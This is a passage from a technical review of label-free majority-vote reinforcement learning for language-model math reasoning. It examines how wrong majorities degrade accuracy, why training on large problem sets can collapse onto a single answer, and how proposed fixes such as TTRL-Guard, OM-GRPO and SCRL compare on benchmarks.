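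The models differed greatly. These are the results on MATH-500, in percent:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | 2.8 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Degraded | 53.8 | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| Learned | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Test accuracy, before → after | 43.9 → 52.1 | 77.2 → 81.0 | 52.9 → 89.1 |

Before training, Qwen3-4B reliably solved most problems, so its votes mostly reinforced correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B was often right but seldom consistently. AIME 2025 was far too hard for it. It failed almost every problem on every attempt, so training could hardly lower its accuracy. Lin and colleagues find the most damage when a model is good enough to produce plausible wrong answers that attract a majority, but not good enough to recover from them.

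The 31-to-1 ratio depends heavily on one run. Llama accounts for 269 of the 342 cases of degradation on MATH-500, which supplies 500 of the 530 problems. The ratio also depends on how Lin and colleagues define the categories. "Learned" requires an initial accuracy below 15 percent, so a problem that rises from 20 to 95 percent counts as "marginal stable". This helps explain how Qwen3-4B could gain 36 points while learning almost nothing by this measure. Improvement before the first three checkpoints doesn't count as learning either, because it raises the initial accuracy.

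A problem can count as "degraded" even if the correct answer still wins the vote, as when it drops from 80 to 55 percent. Some categories also overlap. A drop from 85 to 62 percent meets the conditions for both "degraded" and "stable always right". Most of Llama's losses were much larger, though, and its degraded problems dropped by an average of 63 points.

Those losses are hard to reconcile with the model's test accuracy. After an average drop of 63 points, the degraded problems can have averaged at most 37 percent accuracy. The always-wrong problems, another 36.4 percent of the total, ended below 50 percent by definition. Even if every other problem reached the highest final accuracy its category allows, the model would average about 45 percent. Its reported test accuracy is 52.1 percent, so the losses and the test accuracy can't be measuring the same thing. The 53.8 percent figure is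 therefore best treated as a sign of widespread damage instead of an exact count.

Wang and colleagues found less damage when they trained the same Llama model on MATH-500 with PC-Dr.DPO. The final policy still solved about 90 percent of the problems that the initial majority had solved. Unlike TTRL, PC-Dr.DPO has a safeguard against forgetting, so we cannot tell from this comparison which estimate is more accurate for TTRL.

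Degraded problems also do not fit the theorem. An initial accuracy of at least 50 percent means that the correct answer normally leads the vote, so training on that problem alone should have strengthened it. If the measurements are right, the correct answer lost its initial majority. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a plausible wrong answer that wins some votes and gradually suppresses the correct one. This could happen when the two answers are nearly tied. For problems that began well above 50 percent, interference from updates on other problems seems more likely, though they did not test this.

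### Rising averages and lost answers

Average accuracy can rise even as accuracy falls on many problems. In a hypothetical set of ten problems, the share of correct responses rises from 70 to 100 percent on six, falls from 55 to 5 percent on three, and stays at zero on the last. The average rises from 58.5 to 61.5 percent, although the model has become worse at three problems and hasn't learned to solve any that it usually got wrong before.

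Sharpening can raise the model's average accuracy without changing any majority answer. If every rollout ends up giving its problem's first majority answer, the model's average accuracy equals the accuracy of the original vote. This is an improvement whenever the vote was more accurate than a single response.

Hwang and Hwang selected 128 MATH-500 problems so that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most common answer was wrong on half of them. If the model always gave that answer, its average accuracy would be 50 percent. After 200 steps of TTRL, average accuracy had risen from 35.4 to 48.1 percent, but the accuracy of the majority answers had not improved. In six runs, at least 95 percent of the readable answers agreed for 66 to 79 percent of the problems tracked for collapse. These excluded problems where the model had been nearly unanimous from the start.

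Hwang and Hwang used a separate model, trained to grade reasoning, to pick the best of 32 responses. It reached 60.3 percent accuracy with responses from the model before TTRL, but only 52.6 percent with responses from the model after TTRL. Although TTRL had improved single responses, picking from 32 became less accurate because fewer sets contained a correct solution.

Rising agreement is also a poor measure of progress. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training on voted labels with training on true labels, using Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Agreement rose much faster with voted labels, but accuracy did not rise to match.

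### The flip rate as a warning sign

Without an answer key, a developer cannot see accuracy fall on a particular problem, but can see how often the majority answer changes. Lin and colleagues define a problem's *flip rate* as the share of the last five steps in which the majority answer differed from the one before. If six successive votes give 12, 15, 12, 12, 15 and 15, the answer has changed in three of five steps, so the flip rate is 0.6. If the next five votes all give 15, the rate drops to zero.

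In Lin and colleagues' runs, the flip rate typically rose early in training and then fell as the votes settled. With Llama on MATH-500, 41.1 percent of sampled responses were correct while the flip rate was high, compared with 3.3 percent after it had dropped. On problems that ended as degraded or always wrong, the correct answer won about 58 percent of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the *correct-answer extinction window*, and report that degraded problems rarely recovered after this window.

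A falling flip rate shows that competition between answers has ended, but like the vote share, it doesn't show whether the winning answer is correct. It also cannot detect a wrong answer that dominates from the first vote, because that majority never changes.

#### What TTRL-Guard changes

Lin and colleagues built TTRL-Guard to act during this window. It adds three measures to TTRL:

- **Smaller updates for unstable problems.** The weight of a problem falls as its flip rate rises, by up to half. Problems that combine a high flip rate with strong agreement lose a further 30 percent.
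- **A small reward for other common answers.** While the flip rate is above 0.3, any answer with at least a quarter of the rollouts earns a small reward even if it loses the vote.
- **Skipped updates after a contest.** If a problem once had a high flip rate and its leading answer now averages more than half the rollouts, training skips it 70 percent of the time.

The weight in the first measure has to apply to the loss, as it does in TTRL-Guard's combined objective. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same number would have no effect, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation.

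None of these measures can identify the correct answer. If eight rollouts gave 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once, the second measure would reward 15 but not 9, regardless of which answer was correct. The third slows training on problems where the correct answer won a contested vote as well as on those where it lost.

Still, accuracy improved for all three models. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. SCOPE, another modification of TTRL, weights votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps.

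| Average accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

The most striking gain was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 15.6 percent with TTRL to 24.1 percent. Lin and colleagues call this a 54 percent improvement, but on 30 problems it is between two and three more correct answers.

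TTRL-Guard's effect looks much larger on individual problems than on test accuracy. On MATH-500, it reduced the share of problems that were degraded or marginally degraded from 60.2 to 28.0 percent for Llama and from 15.8 to 5.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Yet test accuracy rose by only 5.2 points for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen. If TTRL-Guard had prevented that many large losses, accuracy should have risen more, which is another reason to doubt that the categories measure lost accuracy precisely.

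Differences in the flip rate appear before differences in accuracy, and Lin and colleagues take this order as causal evidence that controlling the flips produces the gains. The order alone cannot establish this, because TTRL-Guard also changes the size and number of updates. On AMC, Qwen2.5-7B finished only 1.4 points higher with TTRL-Guard than with TTRL, a difference of about one problem in 83. Lin and colleagues recommend TTRL-Guard for models that start with roughly 30 to 70 percent accuracy, and warn that settings chosen for one dataset may do harm on another.

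### The same loop with DPO

Preference pairs can strengthen a wrong majority just as rewards can. With a fixed reference model, DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns to prefer the chosen answer. Wang and colleagues instead reset the reference to the latest policy before every update, and ScPO does so once per round. Each new pair therefore starts with the same weight, however strongly the policy already favours the majority answer.

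Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on AIME 2025, where the model had solved only 0.8 percent of problems before training. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels stayed close to zero throughout, but agreement rose steadily until almost all rollouts for a problem gave the same answer. The model's accuracy eventually fell to zero, a small drop because it started so low. The run shows that DPO can produce near-perfect agreement even when almost all the labels are wrong. TTRL also broke down with this model on AIME 2025.

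Once all the rollouts for a problem agree, they yield no more pairs, and the answer can change only through updates on other problems. PC-Dr.DPO makes such a change less likely by storing the first unanimous set of solutions to each problem and training on them again if a later vote disagrees. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, this raised final accuracy from 56.3 to 58.4 percent by protecting answers the model might otherwise have forgotten. But when the first unanimous answer is wrong, this trains the model to return to it.

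## Why training on many problems can end in collapse

Training on one problem's votes strengthens whichever answer leads at the start. In some long runs on large sets of problems, the model ends up giving the same answer to different problems, which this effect does not explain. Accuracy in these runs first rises about as fast as it would with true answers, then drops sharply while the rollouts come to agree almost perfectly.

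### Early gains, then one answer to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME contests, and about 17,400 from DAPO, a harder collection of competition problems. Each step used 16 problems with 32 rollouts per problem, and the reward was the same as in TTRL. The training algorithm, RLOO, resembles GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which were not in the training sets.

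On the MATH and AIME training sets, training with votes reached about the same peak accuracy as training with true answers. On DAPO, the two methods gave similar accuracy at first, but the run with votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the accuracy that true answers eventually gave, and then began to decline. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar decline.

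The share of rollouts that matched the majority jumped just as accuracy fell, and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text and the final answer 1.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy that gives every problem the same answer gets the highest possible reward, because its rollouts always agree. But a policy that consistently gives each problem its own answer gets the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why training would lead to collapse onto a single answer.

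Other experiments have had similar outcomes. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote training on MATH led to sharp declines in three Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions. After 846 steps, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0 again. All the rollouts agreed, so they earned the full reward. This model could still reason, unlike the one that produced incoherent text.

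### The number and difficulty of the problems

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early on, training with votes matched or beat training with true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the batch size for each update and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

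They also trained the model on random subsets of DAPO. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model trained on each problem more often when the subset was smaller.

| Problems in the training set | Average visits to each problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | stable |
| 128 | 150 | stable |
| 512 | 38 | collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | collapse |
| 8,192 | 2 | collapse |
| 16,384 | 1 | collapse |

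Repetition alone does not cause collapse, since the stable runs repeated their problems most. With 32 problems, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely, yet accuracy on those problems stayed high. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held for all three random seeds.

He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, while training on a large set shifts the policy as a whole. By their measure, the policy moved about twice as far from the original model with 512 problems as with 32. Shafayat et al. add that the model's answers to a small set soon stop disagreeing, which leaves nothing to train on, whereas a large set continues to include problems on which the model is undecided. This may be why TTRL, which trains on small benchmarks, often remains stable.

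Collapse does not always begin between 128 and 512 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed stable through ten passes over the 919 AIME problems, and it lasted longer on the 12,000 MATH problems than on DAPO. Difficulty also seems to matter. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, it did not collapse in three passes. This was true whether they chose the problems by the original model's accuracy or by its majority answer's vote share.

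### Gains from wrong majorities

A small training set can improve a model even when almost all its pseudo-labels are wrong. He et al. sampled 64 responses per problem and selected 32 DAPO problems on which more than 40 percent of the responses gave the same wrong answer. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on those problems, choosing each pseudo-label by a vote among eight rollouts. In a few early steps, one or two of the votes picked the correct answer. After 100 steps none did, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

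The experiment didn't compare against random or format-only rewards, which can also raise the scores of Qwen models. It therefore shows that wrong majorities don't always cause collapse, but not that the model learned better reasoning from them.

The comparison of updates in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also shows that wrong labels did more harm when they favoured short responses than when they were random. It uses a cosine, which is 1 if the updates from flawed and true labels point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposing directions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, randomly reversing 20 percent of the true rewards left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule that favoured short responses lowered it to 0.29, and reversing 31 percent by that rule lowered it to −0.13.

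Random errors push the model in different directions, so they largely cancel across a batch, while errors with a common pattern add up. In the first 20 steps of majority-vote training with Qwen3-4B-Base, the voting errors cancelled about as well as random ones. That run is too short to show what happens later. If many problems began to share the same wrong answer, such as 1, their errors would probably stop cancelling.

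### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues use the timing of collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers. They define the *Model Collapse Step* as the training step at which fewer than 1 percent of the voted rewards match the rewards that true answers would give. This share approaches zero when all rollouts agree on wrong answers, because each rollout then gets a reward of 1 instead of 0.

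Among seven models tested from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that took longer to collapse gained more on AIME 2024 when trained with true answers. Collapse time was a better predictor of this gain than the gap between a model's accuracy in one attempt and its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts.

With settings chosen to cause collapse quickly, three of the seven models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. Testing all seven took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training with true answers. Because there were so few models and they fell into two widely separated groups, the test may be better at identifying very unsuitable models than at ranking the rest.

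He and colleagues say that the measure needs no true answers, but their definition compares voted rewards with true ones. A developer without an answer key would need a substitute, such as the share of different problems that receive the same answer.

### A bias that all problems share

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. Besides what it has learned about each problem, a model's weights can contain a general bias towards one answer. Votes on a problem strengthen both that problem's leading answer and the general bias. Every update therefore changes the bias, but only a share of the updates come from any one problem.

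#### The race between separate answers and a common one

The theory starts with $N$ problems that each have two possible answers, A and B. For problem $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability of A, and let $z_i=\log[p_i/(1-p_i)]$ be its log-odds, which are positive when A leads. The log-odds have two parts:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, $v$ is the bias shared by all problems, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the bias affects each one. With votes of three rollouts and a simple reinforcement rule, the average push towards A is

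$$F(z_i)=p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1).$$

The push is positive when A leads, negative when B leads and weak when the model is nearly certain. Ignoring random variation, training changes the log-odds at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\overline{F},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $t$ counts updates and $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems. The first term sharpens each problem separately and shrinks as $N$ grows. The second moves all problems together and does not depend on $N$.

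Suppose A has a probability of 62 percent on half the problems and 38 percent on the rest. The two groups push the shared bias by 0.058 and −0.058, which cancel out, so the bias does not change. A small random shift towards A might raise the probabilities to 65 and 40 percent. The pushes are then 0.067 and −0.047, which average about 0.01 towards A, so the shift grows.

The shift grows while the leading answers have probabilities below about 79 percent. Above that level, it shrinks, because problems where the model already favours A contribute less to it as A becomes more likely. Collapse therefore depends on whether the bias comes to dominate before the model becomes confident on each problem. Training on more problems gives the bias more time to grow, because the model takes longer to become confident on each one.

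Ding calculates the *critical number of problems*, above which the bias is likely to win:

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F_{\max}/F(a)\big]}.$$

Here $a$ is the initial size of the log-odds, assumed equal for all problems, $F_{\max}$ is the strongest possible push, about 0.096, and $\delta$ is the size of the random shift that starts the process. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter.

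In simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. With that value and $\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Initial probability of each problem's leading answer | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 380 |
| 70% | about 1,900 |
| 75% | about 10,000 |
| 79% or more | no collapse at any size |

The first row is close to the sizes at which Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed, but this is not evidence for the theory, because the value of $\lambda$ is only an example. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ in a language model.

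#### Simulations

The simulations added random sampling and majority votes to this simplified model. The initial majority was correct on 80 percent of the problems. With $\lambda=0.1$ and an initial probability of 62 percent, the threshold was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near 80 percent with fewer problems than that, but with more, nearly all problems ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

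With GRPO, the threshold rose from 548 problems when three rollouts voted to 1,557 when sixteen did. It was roughly nine times as high with the Adam optimizer, a relative of the one that Shafayat and colleagues used, as with plain gradient descent. When all problems started above 79 percent, none changed its leading answer, even in much longer runs. A set with 30 percent of problems starting at 57 percent and the rest at 88 percent could still collapse, with a threshold of about 14,700 problems.

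Another kind of shared learning protects against collapse. If training on one problem makes the model more confident in its separate answers to the others, all the answers settle sooner. When this effect was strong enough, the simulations did not collapse at any size tested.

#### A test on a small Transformer

Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The networks first learned from correct labels until they were 82 to 92 percent accurate, then trained only on their own votes. For one standard network, none of six runs collapsed when it trained on 16 problems, but all six did when it trained on 512 or more.

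A second version processed each input twice, once with its two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, which cancelled out any general preference for one answer. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back in, 335 of 336 did. This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse, at least in a small network with two possible answers.

The theory was much less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured each network before label-free training and used simulations to estimate its risk of collapse. A prediction counted as right if the estimated risk and the observed collapse rate were on the same side of 50 percent. The simulations were right for 71 percent of the combinations of network and dataset size, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73 percent.

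The simulations were better at ranking runs by risk than at estimating the risk, which they put too low. The average predicted chance of collapse was 46 percent, but 71 percent of the runs collapsed. One network that should almost never have collapsed did so in 17 of 42 runs. Part of the error arose because training changed how strongly the problems influenced one another, while the predictions used only the initial strengths.

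Shared changes other than a bias towards one answer can also ruin accuracy. In another experiment, Ding added a term that rewarded a balanced mix of answers. When the term was strong enough, the network stopped giving one answer to everything, but it learned a balanced rule unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to about 50 percent.

### Blocking the reward on answer tokens

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, locate the problem in the few tokens that state the final answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on 7,500 MATH problems. In the last 50 steps, almost every answer it gave was 1. Accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, which matches the share of problems whose true answer was 1. Meanwhile, the average training reward rose from 1.35 to 1.996, close to the maximum of 2 for agreement and correct formatting combined.

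#### The shortcut

Their explanation resembles the shared bias in Ding's theory. They treat each possible answer $k$ as a single unit whose score for prompt $x$ is

$$\ell_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k.$$

The vector $h(x)$ is the network's internal state just before the answer, and $w_k$ measures how strongly that state supports answer $k$. The number $b_k$ is a bias that is the same for every prompt. A GRPO update changes it in proportion to

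$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,a_i=k}\hat A_i,$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts, $a_i$ is the answer of rollout $i$ and $\hat A_i$ is its advantage. If five of eight rollouts answer 1, each has an advantage of 0.77, and the bias for 1 gets a push of 5 × 0.77/8 = 0.48. This raises the probability of 1 on other prompts too, so it wins more votes there. Once every rollout answers 1, nothing pushes the model away from that answer.

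The penalty for moving away from the reference model does little to prevent this. It adds up over tokens, so changing a few answer tokens adds a smaller penalty than changing a long solution. In the experiments, the probabilities of answer tokens moved away from the original model's much faster than those of reasoning tokens. In one example, the model correctly derived that two numbers add up to −5/3, then gave 1 as its final answer.

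#### What OM-GRPO changes

Outcome-Masked GRPO (OM-GRPO) still calculates rewards from the final answers. It updates the reasoning and formatting tokens as usual but blocks the reward's gradient on the tokens inside the answer box. A vote for 1 can therefore strengthen the reasoning that led to that answer, but not the answer tokens directly.

The method also rewards each rollout according to its answer's share of the votes, as in EMPO. To get more votes with little extra compute, the model reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short final answer after each pair. Eight rollouts form 56 ordered pairs, so the vote has 64 answers, including the original eight.

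Ye and colleagues tested three models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The table gives average scores. The majority-voting scores come from the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, so they leave out the later collapse.

| Average score | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.96 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
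| Majority voting, best checkpoint | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| OM-GRPO | 35.19 | 31.21 | 43.25 |
| True answers | 35.55 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

OM-GRPO scored within a point of training with true answers on all three models. Its lead over majority voting was small for Llama. Its main advantage was stability, as it did not collapse in ten passes over the training problems. When Ye and colleagues removed the mask and kept the other changes, training collapsed.

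They also tried blocking only part of the reward's gradient on answer tokens. With a quarter of the usual gradient, training remained stable. With half, accuracy gradually declined, and with three quarters it quickly collapsed. This is stronger evidence for the mask than the average scores are, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

The method needs extra computation, mostly to collect answers to the paired solutions. A training step for Qwen3-1.7B-Base took 59 seconds, compared with 38 for majority voting.

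The same shortcut can appear without a vote. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, Ye and colleagues rewarded the model for being certain about the tokens in its answer. The model learned to answer nearly every prompt with three dots when trained without the mask, but continued to produce useful text when trained with it.

Ye and colleagues describe the mask as a proven safeguard, but they prove only that the reward cannot directly reinforce answer tokens. Updates to reasoning tokens still change weights that also help produce the answer, so a common bias could develop indirectly. The argument that training would discourage this depends on the penalty for changing the reasoning.

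Training can also collapse when the reward doesn't come from voting on answers. In a comparison of rewards, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with three reward models that score the reasoning instead of counting answers, and all three runs collapsed within about 40 steps.

### Where the two explanations differ

The two accounts agree on the basic mechanism, and the answer bias $b_k$ is one possible form of the shared bias $v$. Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on majority answers taken from the original model and kept fixed, and it reached similar accuracy without collapsing. Both accounts fit this result, because when the labels are fixed, a growing preference for 1 cannot make 1 the pseudo-label for more problems.

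Ding's theory better explains why training on 32 problems was safe and training on 512 was not, because it predicts an effect of dataset size, which Ye and colleagues' argument does not consider. It also predicts that problems on which the model is already confident are safer, which is consistent with the stable run on the easiest third of DAPO. However, near-unanimous votes also push the answer tokens weakly, so that run does not rule out Ye and colleagues' explanation.

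The answer-token account is more specific than Ding's theory about where the damage begins. In Ding's theory, the shared bias can be anywhere in the network, and the theory doesn't predict which tokens will change first. The answer-token account fits the Qwen2.5-3B model that reasoned correctly and then answered 0. It fits less well with the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model whose whole response became incoherent, unless the damage started in the answer and later spread.

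The two explanations differ most clearly on masked training with very large sets. If answer tokens are the only important route, OM-GRPO should remain stable however many problems it uses. If other shared weights matter too, masking might only raise the number of problems at which collapse begins, and collapse could return with more or harder problems. Training with and without the mask on sets of several sizes would test this, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

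Neither explanation has been tested on very large models. Ding did not test any pretrained language model. The largest model Ye and colleagues tested was Qwen3-14B-Base. Majority voting on MATH raised its validation accuracy from 76.3 to 79.8 percent, but accuracy then fell to 75.1. With OM-GRPO, accuracy reached 80.6 percent and ended at 80.3. The same model did collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on DAPO, so 14 billion parameters are not enough to prevent collapse. Larger models may be confident on more problems, which would make them safer under Ding's theory. However, the small network that collapsed despite a predicted risk near zero is a reason not to rely on this.

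## Methods for limiting the harm of wrong majorities

Researchers have proposed many changes to majority-vote training that should make wrong majorities less harmful. Some reduce the influence of weak votes, some collect votes from less similar sources, and some check answers against evidence from outside the vote. Safeguards against collapse, such as OM-GRPO's mask on answer tokens, address a different problem and do not directly correct the vote.

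Most of these remedies help only with unstable majorities, which resampling could easily reverse. For example, a wrong answer with 10 of 32 rollouts has an unstable majority if the correct answer has 8. The remedies are less useful when the wrong answer has 29 of 32 rollouts and keeps about that share however often the model samples.

### Giving weak votes less influence

#### Abstention and negative labels

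*What If Consensus Lies?* introduces SCRL (Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning), which changes TTRL so that a majority answer earns a reward only if it gets at least 37.5 percent of the rollouts and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 rollouts, this means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five.

SCRL also penalises answers that are probably wrong. An answer is penalised if it appears in fewer than 12.5 percent of the rollouts and the model was more uncertain than average when generating those rollouts. SCRL measures uncertainty as the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions over a response, which is high when the probability is spread across many tokens. The uncertainty condition is meant to protect rare correct answers. In Qwen2.5-3B's first rollouts on AMC, correct solutions had an average entropy of 0.225 and incorrect ones 0.279.

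In the unstable case, suppose that 10 rollouts end in 12, 8 end in 15, and the other 14 all have different answers. TTRL would reward the 10 that end in 12. SCRL rewards no answer, but if eight of those 14 different answers have above-average uncertainty, it penalises them. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the other 24 rollouts all get a positive advantage of about 0.58, leaving aside a small adjustment for uncertainty. Both 12 and 15 therefore become more probable, and training does not yet settle on either.

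The table compares SCRL with TTRL, using 32 rollouts for voting and 16 of those for training. Minerva is a set of science problems that require calculation.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 1.9 | 23.2 | 50.0 | 21.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 | 68.2 | 29.5 | 25.7 |
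| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before training | 4.6 | 34.0 | 46.5 | 10.1 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 16.8 | 65.7 | 85.7 | 14.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL | 26.9 | 66.9 | 85.6 | 41.6 | 25.4 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL's average lead over TTRL is 7.7 points, but most of it comes from Minerva, where TTRL broke down during training and never scored above 14.5 percent. Without Minerva, the lead is 2.8 points. On AIME 2025, the smaller model's gain of 5.8 points amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems.

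The smaller model did worse on Minerva with SCRL than with TTRL. *What If Consensus Lies?* attributes this to excessive abstention. The model lacked the physics knowledge to answer consistently, and correct answers with different rounding or notation counted as different votes. Few answers reached the threshold, so the model got little positive training.

Abstention alone may do harm. When trained without the negative labels, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2 percent on AIME 2025, slightly less than before training. When trained without the thresholds for positive labels, it scored 3.9 percent on AIME 2025 and 41.8 percent on AMC, where the full method reached 41.5 percent. The thresholds therefore seem to matter mainly on problems that are hard for the model.

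SCRL also preserved more variety than TTRL. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B produced at least one correct response in 16 attempts on 67.5 percent of AMC problems. After training on AIME 2025, it did so on 54.2 percent with TTRL and 60.2 percent with SCRL.

None of this helps with a stable wrong majority. A wrong answer given by 29 of 32 rollouts easily passes both thresholds and earns a reward. If the other three rollouts are correct but uncertain, SCRL penalises them.

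#### Vote-dependent weights in PC-Dr.DPO

Prompt-Conditional Distributionally Robust DPO (PC-Dr.DPO), the method from Wang and colleagues that earlier sections compared with TTRL, still trains on weak majorities but does so more cautiously. For each preference pair $i$, let $\nu_i=\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l))$, the probability that DPO's comparison currently gives to the labelled order. Within each prompt, the pairs get weights

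$$w_i=\frac{\nu_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j\nu_j^{1/T}},\qquad T=2\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the vote share of the leading answer. The number $T$ is a temperature for the weights and has nothing to do with the sampling temperature.

Suppose a prompt has two pairs, with $\nu$ equal to 0.8 and 0.2. If the leading answer has 5 of 8 votes, $T$ is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If it has 10 of 32 votes, $T$ is 0.625 and the weights are 0.90 and 0.10. A smaller vote share moves weight towards the pair whose answers the policy already ranks in the labelled order. DPO makes only small changes for such pairs, so the update tends to shrink. Wang and colleagues prove that lowering $T$ lowers an upper limit on the size of the update.

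The effect may be small in practice. PC-Dr.DPO resets the reference model before every step, so each $\nu$ starts at 0.5 and all the weights start equal, differing only after the first gradient update within the step. Even so, a fixed temperature reduced Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 45.8 to 42.0 percent on AMC, a difference of about three problems, and from 73.3 to 72.3 percent on MATH-500.

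The full method also replaces the vote count with a sum of log probability ratios. For each rollout, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the rollout's probability under the latest policy to its probability under the previous one, then sums these values for each answer. The answer with the highest total wins, so an answer with fewer votes can win if the last update made its solutions more probable. Counting votes instead lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on AMC and 1.9 on MATH-500. Because the score depends on the model's own recent training, it can also reinforce an earlier mistake.

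Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and compared PC-Dr.DPO with TTRL, with Co-Reward, which uses rephrased questions, and with RENT, which rewards confident predictions. They report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of these in 24 of 30 settings, counting 18 wins, four ties and two settings in which every method collapsed, including PC-Dr.DPO. Those two settings were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AIME 2025. TTRL and Co-Reward each collapsed in three settings, and RENT in eleven. All scores come from the end of training, so they include late declines that a developer without an answer key might miss.

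Wang and colleagues designed the method for majorities that are wrong by chance, and it applies less caution to stable wrong majorities. A wrong answer with 29 of 32 votes gives $T=1.81$, which makes the weights more equal than in either example above.

#### Rewards for more than one answer

DARE and RESTRAIN let answers other than the majority influence the update. DARE, from *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divides each answer's vote count by the average uncertainty of its rollouts and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives an adjusted share $\hat p(a)$ for each answer $a$. The reward is

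$$r(a)=\hat p(a)+\alpha\,(1-f_a)(1-u_a),$$

where $f_a$ is the ordinary vote share, $u_a$ is the average uncertainty and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for answers that are rare but that the model produced with little uncertainty. DARE drops answers whose adjusted share is very small, then recalculates the rewards.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate GRPO update for each distinct answer, using that answer as the pseudo-label. It then combines the updates, giving more weight to those from answers with more votes.

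The next table uses the earlier example of eight rollouts, with five answers of 12, two of 15 and one of 9. The assumed average uncertainties for these answers are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. For DARE, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and no answer is dropped. For RESTRAIN, the weights follow a bell curve that peaks at unanimous support and has a width of 0.5. The table leaves out GRPO's clipping and RESTRAIN's separate weights for prompts.

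| Advantage of each rollout | Ends in 12 | Ends in 15 | Ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| SCRL | 0.77 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| DARE | 0.52 | 0.00 | −2.58 |
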